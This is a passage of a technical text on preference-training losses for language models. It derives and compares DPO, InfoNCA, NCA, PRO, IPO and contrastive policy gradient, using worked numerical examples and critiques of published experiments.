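The DPO loss is the reward model's loss with β times the log-ratio in place of the reward. Rafailov and colleagues call that quantity the implicit reward, and they prove that the substitution loses no generality. Subtracting β log Z from any reward function turns it into the implicit reward of some policy. Because β log Z depends only on the prompt, subtracting it changes neither the predicted choices nor the optimal policy.

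In the three-output example with β = 0.5, minimising the loss gives π*. The margin of A over B is θ₂, and the margin of A over C is θ₁ − θ₂. To match the Bradley–Terry probabilities, β times each margin must equal 1, so θ₂ = 2 and θ₁ = 4, which are the parameters of π*.

### The gradient beside the policy gradient

The derivative of −log σ(z) is −σ(−z). Since π_ref is frozen, the gradient of m is ∇log π(y_w) − ∇log π(y_l), so a step that lowers the loss goes along

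β σ(−βm) [ ∇log π(y_w) − ∇log π(y_l) ]

The factor σ(−βm) is the probability, under the model's implicit reward, that the rejected response y_l would be preferred. It is 0.5 at the start of training, rises to 0.98 when the model strongly favours the rejected response (βm = −4), and falls to 0.02 when it strongly favours the chosen one (βm = 4). This limits the danger of negative weights, because the gradient term that lowers the probability of y_l shrinks as the margin m grows. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without the factor could make the language model degenerate.

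We can write the policy gradient in a similar form. Sample y₁ and y₂ independently from the current policy, and use each output's reward as the other's baseline. An unbiased estimate of the policy gradient is then

½ (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) [ ∇log π(y₁) − ∇log π(y₂) ]

The bracketed term is the same as in DPO, but the outputs come from a different source. DPO uses a fixed set of judged pairs, so the developer doesn't have to generate text during training. But if the policy starts to produce a new kind of bad output, no pair in the dataset will correct it.

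The factor in front of the bracket also differs. In the policy gradient it is the reward gap, whereas in DPO it is the model's current error. At the start of training, a pair in which y_w is slightly better gets exactly the same weight, β/2, as a pair in which it is far better. The size of the gap affects DPO only through disagreement among the labels. If a fraction p of judges choose y₁, and m is the margin of y₁ over y₂, the average DPO update for the pair is

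β (p − σ(βm)) [ ∇log π(y₁) − ∇log π(y₂) ]

The DPO update stops when the model's predicted preference probabilities match how often each response is preferred in the data. A policy gradient on the plain reward needs the KL penalty to provide such a stopping point.

DPO also gives the two log-probabilities equal and opposite weights in every pair. The paired policy gradient above does too, but developers more often compare each output's reward with an average. Two good outputs can then both receive positive weights, and two bad ones negative weights. DPO always favours one output in each pair, even if both are excellent or terrible. Its loss depends only on the margin, so the preferred output's own probability can fall during training, as discussed in a later section.

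Despite these differences, the first update can have the same direction. If the developer draws both outputs in each pair from π_ref and the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, the average DPO update at the start of training is 2β times a policy gradient in which an output's reward is its chance of beating a random output from π_ref. In the example, that chance is 0.68 for A and 0.45 for B and C. The average DPO update is (0.032, −0.028), which has the same direction as the policy gradient of (0.14, −0.12) and about a quarter of its length. With more than two levels of reward, the directions generally differ because the chance of winning does not rise in proportion to the reward.

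### Conditions for a shared optimum

For a single pair, the DPO loss averaged over labels is

−p log σ(βm) − (1 − p) log σ(−βm)

This is smallest when σ(βm) = p. If the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, βm must then equal the reward gap. The policy π* satisfies this for every pair, so it minimises the DPO loss however often each pair occurs in the data.

The argument assumes that the choice model is correct. Under Bradley–Terry, if 73% of people choose X over Y and 73% choose Y over W, then 88% must choose X over W. People who prefer X to Y, Y to W and W to X violate this, and so can a population with divided tastes. Even when the choice model is wrong, DPO gives the same result as the two-stage method, with the same error, provided that the reward model can represent any reward function and the developer fits it to the same pairs with the same loss. The choice model needs to be correct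 only if DPO is to reach the optimum for people's true rewards.

There must also be enough labels for the observed frequencies to approach the true ones. Many datasets have only one label per pair, which makes p equal to 1. The loss then keeps falling as the margin grows, and the minimum lies at an infinite margin, where the dispreferred output has probability zero. Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, show that such a minimum does not depend on π_ref at all, for any positive β. A separate reward model has the same problem, since its loss has the same form. But a developer can stop fitting the reward model while its scores are still moderate, and the KL penalty in the second stage will then hold the policy near the reference model. DPO has no second stage, so it relies on early stopping or other limits on the policy itself. (IPO, a related method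 covered with the contrastive policy gradient below, changes the loss to avoid infinite margins.)

The comparisons must also connect all the outputs that the reference model can produce, directly or through a chain of other comparisons. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, call this a connected comparison graph. In the example, comparing A with B and A with C is enough to determine the whole policy. No dataset of real text comes close to connecting all the possible outputs, so the model has to generalise from a tiny fraction of them. The two-stage method can at least score new outputs during training, though it extrapolates those scores from the same comparisons. The section on contrastive policy gradients has a numerical example of what missing coverage can do.

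Rafailov and colleagues would ideally sample the pairs from π_ref. If an unknown model produced the pairs, they first train a model on the preferred outputs by maximum likelihood and use it as π_ref, which brings the reference model closer to the data.

Finally, the policy must be able to represent π*, and training must reach the minimum. An early experiment by Rafailov and colleagues shows how much the last condition matters. GPT-2-large, a small model from 2019, completed film reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied both the preference labels and the true reward. The experiment compared DPO with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient algorithm that limits the size of each update. DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO used the classifier's true reward. Both methods were meant to maximise the same J, so the result shows that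 DPO optimised it better, rather than that DPO has a better target.

When a model of about 6 billion parameters was trained to summarise forum posts, GPT-4 rated its summaries above human-written ones 61% of the time with DPO and 57% with PPO. These results date from 2023 and are weak evidence of how the two methods would compare on current models if both were well tuned.

### Limited policies and the direction of the KL divergence

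In practice, the policy's architecture, weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and early stopping all constrain it. Hu and colleagues prove that under such a constraint, DPO and reward maximisation can have different optima.

Their proof uses a special case in which each prompt has two possible outputs, π_ref gives each a probability of 1/2, and β = 1. The probabilities of the two outputs sum to one, so

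σ(m) = π(y_w) / (π(y_w) + π(y_l)) = π(y_w)

The DPO loss is therefore −log π(y_w), which is ordinary likelihood training on the preferred outputs. Each output y is preferred with probability π*(y), so the average loss equals KL(π*‖π) plus a constant. Reward maximisation lowers KL(π‖π*) instead. As before, the direction of the KL divergence matters only if the policy cannot reach π*.

Hu and colleagues do not name a particular constraint in the proof, but one is easy to construct. Suppose the policy must give the same probabilities on two equally common prompts, while π* gives the first output a probability of 0.9 on one prompt and 0.5 on the other. DPO then gives that output the average probability, 0.70, while reward maximisation gives it 0.75. The theorem is therefore correct, and it concerns the "same optimum" sense of equivalence. It does not contradict the original result, which assumes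 an unrestricted policy.

The explanation in terms of KL direction is less general than the theorem. With three or more outputs, DPO fits choices within pairs, and its average loss is no longer KL(π*‖π) plus a constant. We can check this by freezing θ₂ at zero again in the three-output example, with β = 0.5, and adding DPO to the earlier comparison:

| Training method | Final probability of A |
|---|---|
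| Reward maximisation, which minimises KL(π‖π*) | 0.41 |
| Weighted likelihood, which minimises KL(π*‖π) | 0.46 |
| DPO, both outputs in each pair drawn from π_ref | 0.40 |
| DPO, all three pairs equally common | 0.35 |

DPO does not match weighted likelihood in either case, and its result depends on which pairs the dataset contains.

Hu and colleagues also tested the effect of a constraint numerically. They trained a policy over three outputs with each method and added the same penalty, α times the squared size of the policy, to both losses. The two trained policies were almost identical at α = 0, which confirms that the methods share an optimum when the policy is unconstrained. The policies moved apart as α increased, which confirms that a penalty makes the optima differ. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the KL direction, though, because the same coefficient can give the penalty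 a different relative strength in two losses of different scale.

From this they conclude that DPO's practical success cannot simply be credited to its link with reward maximisation. They also derive the same loss from a simple Gaussian model with no reward. Their conclusion seems right for real networks, which are always limited in some way.

Another of their criticisms is that DPO changes the reference model even on prompts where it is already ideal, meaning that its output probabilities match people's choice frequencies. This happens unless people are indifferent, because π* multiplies π_ref by exp(r/β) on every prompt. Hu and colleagues prove a version of this for a broad family of preference losses. The criticism applies equally to reward maximisation with a KL penalty, which shares DPO's objective and has the same π*, so switching to reinforcement learning would not remove the problem.

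### Stored pairs and fresh samples

DPO's dependence on a stored dataset leads some researchers to doubt that its optimum is π* even for an unrestricted policy. Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Reveal the Mystery of DPO*, organise training methods by how much each one needs to know about the reward:

| What the loss compares | Information needed about the reward | Related method |
|---|---|---|
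| The policy and the optimal distribution | Exact values | Soft actor-critic, a general reinforcement learning algorithm |
| The implicit reward and the true reward | Exact values | Direct reward optimisation |
| Differences in implicit reward and in true reward | Differences only | IPO, approximately |
| Predicted and actual choice probabilities | Choices only | DPO |

The four losses provably have the same optimum when the outputs come from the current policy. This adds to the original derivation by showing that a developer can give up exact rewards, and even reward differences, without changing that optimum.

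DPO uses stored pairs, whereas the loss in the last row uses fresh ones. The pair-by-pair argument shows that π* minimises the DPO loss for any distribution of pairs, and it is the only minimum if the comparisons connect all the outputs. Su and colleagues conclude instead that DPO's target is not π*. They write the on-policy loss as the DPO loss plus two further terms, one of which is zero only if the current policy equals the policy that produced the data. But two losses can have different values and still be smallest at the same policy, and later in the paper Su and colleagues describe π* as DPO's optimal solution. The source of the data does matter when the policy is limited, as the difference between 0.40 and 0.35 shows, or when the pairs leave out some outputs.

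They also prove, for a simple softmax policy, an upper bound on the smallest gradient that DPO reaches in a given number of steps. Part of this bound shrinks as β falls, which they take to mean that a smaller β speeds up convergence but moves the policy further from π_ref. But the DPO gradient contains β as a factor, so a small β makes the gradient small even when the policy is far from its optimum. A small β also puts the optimum further away, because the required margin is the reward gap divided by β.

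The same caution applies to their advice to choose pairs in which one response has both a much higher reward and a much higher probability under the current policy than the other. DPO's sigmoid factor is small on pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin. These pairs produce small gradients partly because the model has little left to learn from them.

### The dispute over conditional equivalence

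Yang and colleagues make a stronger claim than Hu and colleagues. In a paper from May 2026, they state that DPO and reward maximisation are equivalent if and only if π* gives the preferred output a higher probability than the dispreferred one in every training pair. The formula for π* gives

log(π*(y_w)/π*(y_l)) = log(π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)) + (r(y_w) − r(y_l))/β

If the reference model favours y_l strongly enough, y_l remains more probable despite the reward term. Yang and colleagues say the two methods have different objectives in this case, but their proof compares optimal policies, so the claim is again about the same optimum.

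The three-output example is a counterexample. With β = 1, π* is about (0.40, 0.07, 0.52), so C remains more probable than A although people choose A over C 73% of the time. The condition fails, yet DPO still has the same optimum, at θ = (2, 1). At that policy, 73% of the labels for this pair favour A and have a sigmoid weight of 0.27, while 27% favour C and have a weight of 0.73, so the products are equal and the updates cancel.

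The error is in the "only if" half of the proof. Yang and colleagues start at π*, raise the preferred output relative to the dispreferred one, and find that the DPO loss falls. But they count only the labels in which y_w won. Under the Bradley–Terry model, y_l sometimes wins too, and those labels cancel the apparent gain. The calculation also never uses the assumption that the condition has failed, so the same step would lower the loss when the condition holds. That contradicts the other half of the theorem, where π* is the DPO optimum. That half assumes Bradley–Terry frequencies and is correct under the usual assumptions about coverage and flexibility, but it doesn't need the extra condition.

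In the appendix, Yang and colleagues accept that the algebra behind DPO holds whichever output π* favours. They attribute the difference to the DPO loss, which always decreases as the margin grows. When each pair has a single label, the loss therefore drives the margin to infinity, which differs from the margin under π* whether or not π* ranks the pair correctly. The obstacle is the shortage of labels, which Hu and colleagues had already described.

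As Yang and colleagues point out, DPO can improve a policy, as measured by its own objective, while the policy still gives the dispreferred output a higher probability than the preferred one. Regularised reward maximisation also allows this, as they acknowledge, because ranking outputs by log-ratio can give a different order from ranking them by probability.

They estimated that with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024, π* would favour the dispreferred output in 45.5% of pairs at β = 0.1. The log-probability difference between the two outputs under the reference model had a standard deviation of 46.69, while the reward term averaged only 0.20. Much of that spread probably comes from differences in length, since every extra token lowers an output's probability.

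The estimate also depends on the scale of the rewards. At β = 0.1, an average of 0.20 means an average reward gap of 0.02. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people would choose the better output in a pair with that gap only 50.5% of the time. If the scores are on another scale, as seems likely, the true rate could be quite different.

Their proposed remedy, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), subtracts an extra amount inside the sigmoid, so the policy needs a larger margin to reach the same loss. On AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a language model judges answers to users' requests, CPO won 26.6% of comparisons after a correction for length, compared with 25.1% for DPO. On the harder Arena-Hard test, the figures were 32.6% and 28.9%.

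The gap was larger when Yang and colleagues deliberately damaged the reference model by training it on the dispreferred outputs from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data. They then applied each method to the rest. DPO's length-corrected win rate was between 15% and 17%, and CPO's was between 24% and 28%. This is good evidence that an extra margin helps when the reference model is poor, but it is not evidence that DPO has departed from reward maximisation. The policy π* also inherits its reference model's faults, and the experiment did not include a policy trained by reinforcement learning from the same damaged model.

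## Noise contrastive alignment: reward weights inside a contrastive loss

DPO uses only which output in each pair people preferred. Many datasets have several outputs for each prompt and a numerical score for each output. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) proposed two losses for such data, InfoNCA and NCA. Both weight outputs by the exponential of their reward, as some forms of reward-weighted likelihood do, but they can also lower an output's probability, as DPO does.

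### Learning a distribution by telling its samples from noise

Noise contrastive estimation is a statistical method that Gutmann and Hyvärinen described in 2012. Suppose half of a set of samples come from an unknown distribution p and half from a known "noise" distribution μ. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a sample y came from p is

p(y) / (p(y) + μ(y)) = σ(log p(y) − log μ(y))

A classifier that learns to tell samples from p apart from samples from μ learns log p(y) − log μ(y). Adding log μ(y) gives log p(y), so training the classifier is a way to estimate p.

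Chen and colleagues take the regularised optimum π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/α)/Z as the unknown distribution and the reference model as the noise. The reward temperature α plays the part that β played in the formula for π*, and β now only scales the log-ratio. The classifier is the policy itself, and its score for an output is the implicit reward from DPO:

s_i = β log(π(y_i)/π_ref(y_i))

Nobody has samples from π*, but an output drawn from π_ref and weighted by exp(r/α)/Z can stand in for one.

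For InfoNCA, imagine K outputs to one prompt, of which one came from π* and the rest from π_ref. The classifier has to find the one from π*. If it is output i, the probability of the whole set is π*(y_i)/π_ref(y_i) times the product of all K reference probabilities. That product is the same for every i, and so is Z, so the probability that output i is the right one depends only on the rewards:

p_i = exp(r_i/α) / Σ_j exp(r_j/α)

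The policy's answer to the same question is

q_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

and the loss is the cross-entropy between the two:

InfoNCA loss = −Σ_i p_i log q_i

Below, p_i is output i's reward share and q_i is its model share. The loss is smallest when p_i equals q_i for every output in the set.

NCA shows the classifier one output at a time and asks whether it came from π* or from π_ref:

NCA loss = −Σ_i [ p_i log σ(s_i) + (1/K) log σ(−s_i) ]

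The first term raises s_i, more strongly for a high reward, and the second lowers it by the same rule for every output.

### Two ways to recover DPO

With two outputs, q for the preferred output is σ(s_w − s_l). As α approaches zero, the preferred output's reward share approaches 1, so the InfoNCA loss becomes −log σ(s_w − s_l), which is the DPO loss. Chen and colleagues give this limit.

With two outputs and α = 1, the reward share of the better output is σ(r_w − r_l), the fraction of people who would choose it under the Bradley–Terry model. InfoNCA is then the DPO loss averaged over many labels per pair. As α → 0, it becomes DPO with a single label per pair, which has its optimum at an infinite margin.

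For positive α, equal shares mean that s_i − s_j = (r_i − r_j)/α, so the log-ratios must differ by (r_i − r_j)/(αβ). Under the usual assumptions about coverage and flexibility, InfoNCA therefore has the same optimum as reward maximisation with a KL penalty coefficient of αβ. The coefficient in the paper's theorem is α, which is correct for β = 1.

### Reward share minus model share

The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to s_i is q_i − p_i, so a step that lowers the InfoNCA loss goes along

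β Σ_i (p_i − q_i) ∇log π(y_i)

The first part, Σ p_i ∇log π(y_i), is reward-weighted likelihood, which trains the model to imitate every output in the set to some degree. The second part subtracts a likelihood gradient weighted by the model shares. This subtraction makes the net weights sum to zero and makes the loss contrastive.

In the three-output example, with each output in the set once and α = β = 1, every log-ratio is zero at the start of training, so every model share is 1/3.

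| Part of the gradient | Weights on A, B, C | Update | Change in log π(A) per unit step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-weighted likelihood | 0.58, 0.21, 0.21 | (0.49, −0.60) | +0.70 |
| Normalising part | −0.33, −0.33, −0.33 | (−0.37, 0.60) | −0.62 |
| InfoNCA | 0.24, −0.12, −0.12 | (0.12, 0) | +0.08 |

Most of the likelihood update imitates the dataset as a whole, and the normalising part cancels this. The remaining update is nearly the same as the (0.11, 0) that the off-policy policy gradient gave on the same data with the average reward as its baseline.

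This is not a coincidence of the example. When the reward gaps are small relative to α and the scaled log-ratios are small too, a softmax is almost linear, and

p_i − q_i ≈ (1/K) [ (r_i/α − s_i) − the average of r_j/α − s_j over the set ]

The bracket is the regularised return minus its average, up to a factor of α. InfoNCA is then close to the off-policy update that Cao and colleagues proved consistent. The two differ when the gaps are large, because a share, unlike a reward, must stay between 0 and 1.

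The weights also change as the policy learns. A's weight is positive while its model share is below 0.58 and negative above that. When the model shares match their targets, the update is zero and the policy is about (0.40, 0.07, 0.52), which is π* for a KL coefficient of 1. Reward-weighted likelihood on the same three outputs has a different optimum, (0.58, 0.21, 0.21), because it fits the weighted frequencies in the dataset and doesn't use the reference model. It reaches π* only if the outputs are sampled from π_ref, whereas InfoNCA reaches π* from any dataset whose comparisons connect all the outputs.

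### Relative and absolute probabilities

Adding the same number to every s_i leaves the model shares unchanged, so InfoNCA can't detect a fall in all the listed outputs together. NCA can. A step that lowers its loss goes along

β Σ_i [ p_i σ(−s_i) − (1/K) σ(s_i) ] ∇log π(y_i)

At the start, both sigmoids equal 1/2 and the NCA weights are 0.12, −0.06 and −0.06, half those of InfoNCA, so the first updates of the two losses have the same direction. If training on other prompts has lowered every scaled log-ratio to −2 in a set with the same rewards, the InfoNCA weights are still 0.24, −0.12 and −0.12, but the NCA weights are 0.47, 0.15 and 0.15, so NCA pushes the likelihoods of all three outputs back up. The NCA weights needn't sum to zero, and their sum acts as a likelihood term that moves the model towards the data when positive and away from it when negative.

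An output's NCA weight is zero when s_i equals its target, log(K p_i). The best output in a set has a reward share p_i of at least 1/K, so its target is never negative, and NCA never trains the model to make that output less likely than it was under the reference model.

InfoNCA would not ask for this either if the data covered every output, because the probabilities have to sum to one and that fixes the missing constant. The two losses differ when some outputs are absent from the data, as almost all possible texts are. In the example, suppose the dataset contains only A and B, and train to convergence with α = β = 1:

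| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| InfoNCA on A and B | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.89 |
| NCA on A and B | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| π* | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.52 |

Both losses give A the right advantage over B. Under InfoNCA, though, A, the only correct output, loses more than half its probability to C, which nobody has judged. InfoNCA permits this, but it happens because A and C share θ₂. If each output had its own parameter, the same training would raise A's probability.

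NCA is guaranteed to reach π* when β = 1, because the targets for all the outputs then add up to a proper probability distribution. When β is below 1, the targets generally add up to more than one, so the policy can't match them all and may miss π*. For α = 1 and β = 0.5 with outputs drawn from π_ref, InfoNCA gives A its optimal probability of 0.65, whereas NCA gives it 0.59. By default, Chen and colleagues set β to 0.01 or 0.1, depending on the dataset. This may matter little for real text, since each listed output has such a small probability that it can grow many times over before the total becomes a constraint.

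### The experiments of 2024

Chen and colleagues first trained Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 instructions. Each instruction has four outputs that GPT-4 rated from 0 to 10. Ordinary DPO used the best output and one of the others, chosen at random. GPT-4 also judged the answers on the two benchmarks, and people compared the answers with those of the DPO model.

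| Method | MT-Bench (out of 10) | AlpacaEval (% wins) | Human preference over DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 6.45 | 85.2 | – |
| DPO, one pair per prompt | 7.34 | 90.6 | 50.0 |
| DPO, best against each of the other three | 7.22 | 91.6 | 58.1 |
| DPO, all six pairs | 7.38 | 90.3 | 48.1 |
| InfoNCA | 7.63 | 92.4 | 56.9 |
| NCA | 7.52 | 90.3 | 59.4 |

Scores for both new losses also rose slightly as the number of outputs per prompt went from two to four. Chen and colleagues conclude that the methods benefit from using all the information in the rewards, and that DPO on many pairs does worse because, unlike them, it is not guaranteed to converge to π*.

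Neither explanation fits the settings well. The default α was 0.01, so unless the researchers rescaled the ratings, a gap of half a point makes the better output's weight e⁵⁰ times as large. Almost all the weight then falls on the best of the four outputs, and how good each one is has almost no further effect on the loss. DPO uses almost the same information when it compares the best output with each of the others, and people liked that version about as much as InfoNCA. The guarantee doesn't distinguish the methods either, because with labels this close to all-or-nothing, both have their optimum at infinite margins.

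In *Multi-Preference Optimization*, Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) later trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on the same dataset and did not reproduce the advantage. On length-corrected AlpacaEval 2, InfoNCA won 14.8% of comparisons with Mistral-7B and 15.9% with Llama-3-8B, against 16.6% and 16.9% for DPO. InfoNCA trailed DPO by three to four points on Arena-Hard, and the results on MT-Bench were mixed. Gupta and colleagues were proposing a competing method, which beat both, but they had no obvious reason to favour DPO over InfoNCA.

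The other experiment by Chen and colleagues used pairs only, so InfoNCA was simply DPO, and the comparison was between DPO and NCA. The main dataset was UltraInteract, which contains preferred and dispreferred solutions to reasoning problems. The scores are averages over eight tests of reasoning, coding and mathematics, in per cent:

| Model | Before | DPO | NCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 24.5 | 25.5 | 35.7 |
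| Mixtral-8×7B | 56.3 | 50.1 | 57.9 |

As the theory predicts, the preferred outputs became less likely under DPO and more likely under NCA on both datasets. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is why NCA does better at reasoning, where the preferred output is often the correct answer and making it less likely has little benefit.

That is plausible, but the scores are not a clean test of it. About three-quarters of the ten-point gap on the smaller model comes from two sets of simple word problems, and DPO did better on one of the two coding tests. Both methods ran with β = 0.1, but the same β doesn't keep a model equally close to its starting point under both losses. In a separate search over settings on UltraFeedback, DPO sometimes collapsed when the policy had moved far from the reference model, while NCA did not. DPO's six-point drop on the larger model could therefore be partly due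 to tuning.

Another test removed the reference model from the loss by replacing the log-ratio with the plain log-probability. InfoNCA's MT-Bench score dropped from 7.63 to 4.65, and adding a likelihood term raised it to 7.15. Without π_ref, the loss contains no information about the starting policy, and the likelihood term served as a substitute for that reference.

### Splitting the DPO loss

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, looked for the cause of falling likelihoods in the DPO loss itself. If a fraction p of judges prefer y₁ to y₂, the average DPO update for the pair has the weight p − σ(s₁ − s₂). We can write this as

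(p − 1/2) − (σ(s₁ − s₂) − 1/2)

Averaged over all pairs, the first bracket is the gradient of an "optimiser" and the second the gradient of a "regulariser":

optimiser = −β E_μ[ score(y) log π(y) ]

regulariser = ½ E_μ[ KL( fair coin ‖ coin with heads probability σ(s₁ − s₂) ) ]

Here μ is the distribution of the judged outputs, and an output's score is its probability of beating another output drawn from μ, minus one half. If the three outputs are equally common and the judges follow the Bradley–Terry model, the scores are 0.15 for A and −0.08 each for B and C. These are in the same proportions as the first InfoNCA weights, which are 0.24 for A and −0.12 each for B and C. The optimiser is a likelihood loss with signed weights, and the regulariser pulls all the log-ratios towards each other.

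The split is useful because only the optimiser needs human judgments. The full regulariser covers every possible output, which is far too many to compute, and standard DPO computes it only on the judged pairs. Guo and colleagues argue that this truncation is why DPO leaves absolute probabilities undetermined. They prove that with the complete regulariser, the ratio of an output's probability to its reference probability is the same value, C, for all unjudged outputs, higher than C for favoured outputs and lower than C for disfavoured ones. Since unjudged outputs hold nearly all the probability in practice, C is close to 1, and a favoured output should end up more likely than it was before training.

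Adding a constant to the log-probabilities of all the judged outputs leaves the optimiser in the truncated loss unchanged, because the scores average zero over those outputs. The truncated regulariser is unchanged too, so only a comparison with something outside the judged set can reveal such a shift. Their description of the optimiser as acting on absolute probabilities until the regulariser overrides it therefore needs correcting.

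Proximalized preference optimisation (PRO) adds that comparison with little extra compute by treating all the unjudged outputs as one combined output, whose probability is 1 minus the total probability of the judged ones. For pairwise data, PRO is then DPO with two extra comparisons per pair. Each one compares a judged output with the combined output and is labelled a tie. This approximation has the same optimum on the judged outputs as the complete regulariser.

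PRO confirms Chen and colleagues' diagnosis that DPO fixes only relative probabilities and that an extra constraint stops the preferred output's probability from falling. But it is evidence against the claim that the contrastive form is at fault, since PRO is also contrastive and only compares more outputs. The example with A and B supports this too, since InfoNCA failed there only because C was not among the outputs compared.

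In the experiments, however, the disagreement largely disappears. The combined output's probability is so close to 1 that its log-ratio barely changes, and Guo and colleagues set it to zero. Each tie then compares a judged output with a constant, which directly constrains that output's absolute log-ratio, much as NCA does, so the success of this version can't show that a purely relative loss is enough.

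The losses do differ in where they stop. These are the scaled log-ratios that minimise each loss for a pair with a single label, if the policy can reach them:

| Loss | Preferred output | Dispreferred output |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Not determined | Infinitely far below the preferred one |
| NCA | 0.69 | Falls without limit |
| PRO, with the combined output's log-ratio set to zero | 0.76 | −0.76 |

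PRO is the only one of the three with a finite optimum for both outputs, so it avoids infinite margins without extra labels.

Guo and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on pairs from UltraFeedback and tracked the log-ratios. Under DPO, the preferred outputs first gained probability and then lost it steadily, while under NCA and PRO they stayed above their starting level. This agrees with the earlier curves, and it comes from a group with a rival method. The benchmark scores were less decisive. Each is the best that a method achieved over a range of β:

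| Test | DPO | NCA | PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected wins (%) | 18.4 | 17.2 | 20.2 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 5.52 | 6.03 | 6.06 |
| ARC, science questions (%) | 61.8 | 58.6 | 61.3 |
| IFEval, checkable instructions (%) | 19.2 | 26.4 | 29.0 |

NCA beat DPO on two of these four tests and lost on the other two, although it kept the preferred outputs more likely throughout. All the methods scored below 1.5% on a mathematics test, so that test is not evidence for or against the advantage in reasoning that Chen and colleagues reported.

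Guo and colleagues also trained Pythia-6.9B, an older open model, on conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, with β = 0.1 for every method. With DPO, the answers grew much longer during training and won fewer comparisons with the dataset's preferred answers. With PRO, both measures held steady. KTO scores each output separately, so a common shift does change its loss, but its average answer still grew from 114 to 236 tokens and its win rate fell by 6.6 points. Guo and colleagues suspect that KTO's gradient fades for good outputs that have already become unlikely. If they are right, a loss that registers the fall in an output's probability must also keep a gradient large enough to reverse it.

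## Contrastive policy gradient: one loss that contains both IPO and policy gradient

InfoNCA turns the rewards of several outputs into shares before it compares them with the policy. Contrastive policy gradient (CoPG) instead fits the policy's log-ratios directly to the rewards. Flet-Berliac and colleagues designed it for rewards that don't come from human preferences, such as unit test results, and wanted it to train on stored data as simply as DPO does.

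### A regression on reward differences

CoPG takes two outputs to the same prompt, y and y′, sampled independently and each with a score. Write Δ for the reward gap r(y) − r(y′), and m for the margin, the log-ratio of y minus the log-ratio of y′. Training maximises

ℓ = (Δ − (β/2) m) m

Without the β term this would be Δm, a likelihood objective with weight Δ on y and −Δ on y′, and it would grow forever as the margin grew. The β term stops that. Completing the square gives

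ℓ = Δ²/(2β) − (β/2)(m − Δ/β)²

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, so maximising ℓ minimises the squared distance between m (the difference between two log-ratios) and Δ/β (the reward difference divided by β). CoPG is therefore a least-squares regression, and the regularised optimum π* fits it perfectly, because under π* the log-ratios of any two outputs differ by exactly Δ/β.

The gradient of ℓ is

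(Δ − βm) [ ∇log π(y) − ∇log π(y′) ]

The bracket is the same as in DPO, and the factor in front is the difference between the two regularised returns. This factor equals the reward gap at the start of training, shrinks as the margin approaches Δ/β, and changes sign if the margin overshoots. Flet-Berliac and colleagues describe the update as raising the likelihood of the better output and lowering that of the worse one in proportion to the reward difference, which is accurate only at the start of training. In DPO with one label per pair, the factor never changes sign, however large the margin becomes.

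### IPO as a fixed reward gap

Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO) in 2023 as an alternative to DPO that is less prone to overfitting. Its data are ordinary labelled pairs without scores. If we give the preferred output in every pair a reward of 1/4 and the dispreferred one a reward of −1/4, then Δ is always 1/2, and CoPG minimises

(m − 1/(2β))²

This is the IPO loss. With these rewards, the gradients of CoPG and IPO are equal at every policy up to a constant factor, so the two methods are the same in the strong sense.

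IPO gives every labelled pair the same target margin, whether the preferred output is slightly better or far better. As in DPO, the size of the difference can affect the learned margin only through how often judges disagree. If a fraction p of them prefer y, the opposing labels pull the margin m towards −1/(2β), and IPO's average loss is smallest at m = (p − 1/2)/β. DPO's is smallest at m = log(p/(1 − p))/β.

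| Judges who prefer y | β × best margin, DPO | β × best margin, IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 73% | 1 | 0.23 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 0.45 |
| 100% | Infinite | 0.5 |

The last row is the common case of one label per pair, where IPO has a finite optimum and DPO doesn't. The second row shows that the same β has different effects in the two methods. In the three-output example with Bradley–Terry judges and β = 0.5, DPO raises A's probability to 0.65, while IPO raises it only to 0.28. IPO would need a β of about 0.12 to reach the same policy as DPO.

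### The update on fresh samples

Now let both outputs come from the current policy. The average CoPG gradient is then 2∇J, twice the policy gradient of the regularised objective. We can check this at the start of the example, where a sample contains A and B in some order with probability 0.04, and A and C with probability 0.28:

0.04·(0, 1) + 0.28·(1, −1) = (0.28, −0.24)

This is twice the policy gradient of (0.14, −0.12). Pairs of B and C contribute nothing because their rewards are equal.

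The agreement also holds for each individual pair. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples several outputs to a prompt and uses the average return of the others as each one's baseline. With two outputs, each is the other's baseline, and the gradient is exactly that of CoPG. For a larger group, summing the CoPG gradient over all pairs gives the RLOO gradient up to a constant, so the pairwise form isn't restricted to groups of two. (GRPO, the subject of the next section, takes its baseline from the whole group.)

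The equality holds only if the sampled outputs are treated as fixed data when differentiating. The average of ℓ over the policy's own samples is not J, and differentiating through the sampling step as well would give a different update. So with on-policy data, CoPG and the policy gradient have the same update but different objectives.

### The optimum and the baseline it requires

The main theorem of Flet-Berliac and colleagues covers all other data. Let y come from a distribution μ₁ and y′ from μ₂. The two distributions can be the same or different, and their probabilities can be unknown. If μ₁, μ₂ and π_ref give non-zero probability to exactly the same outputs, then π* is the only policy that maximizes the average of ℓ.

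At π* the squared term is zero for every pair, and a square can't be negative, so no policy does better. Any policy that does as well must also have zero error on every pair, so all its outputs have the same regularised return c. Then π(y) = π_ref(y) exp((r(y) − c)/β), and since probabilities sum to one, c = β log Z and the policy is π*.

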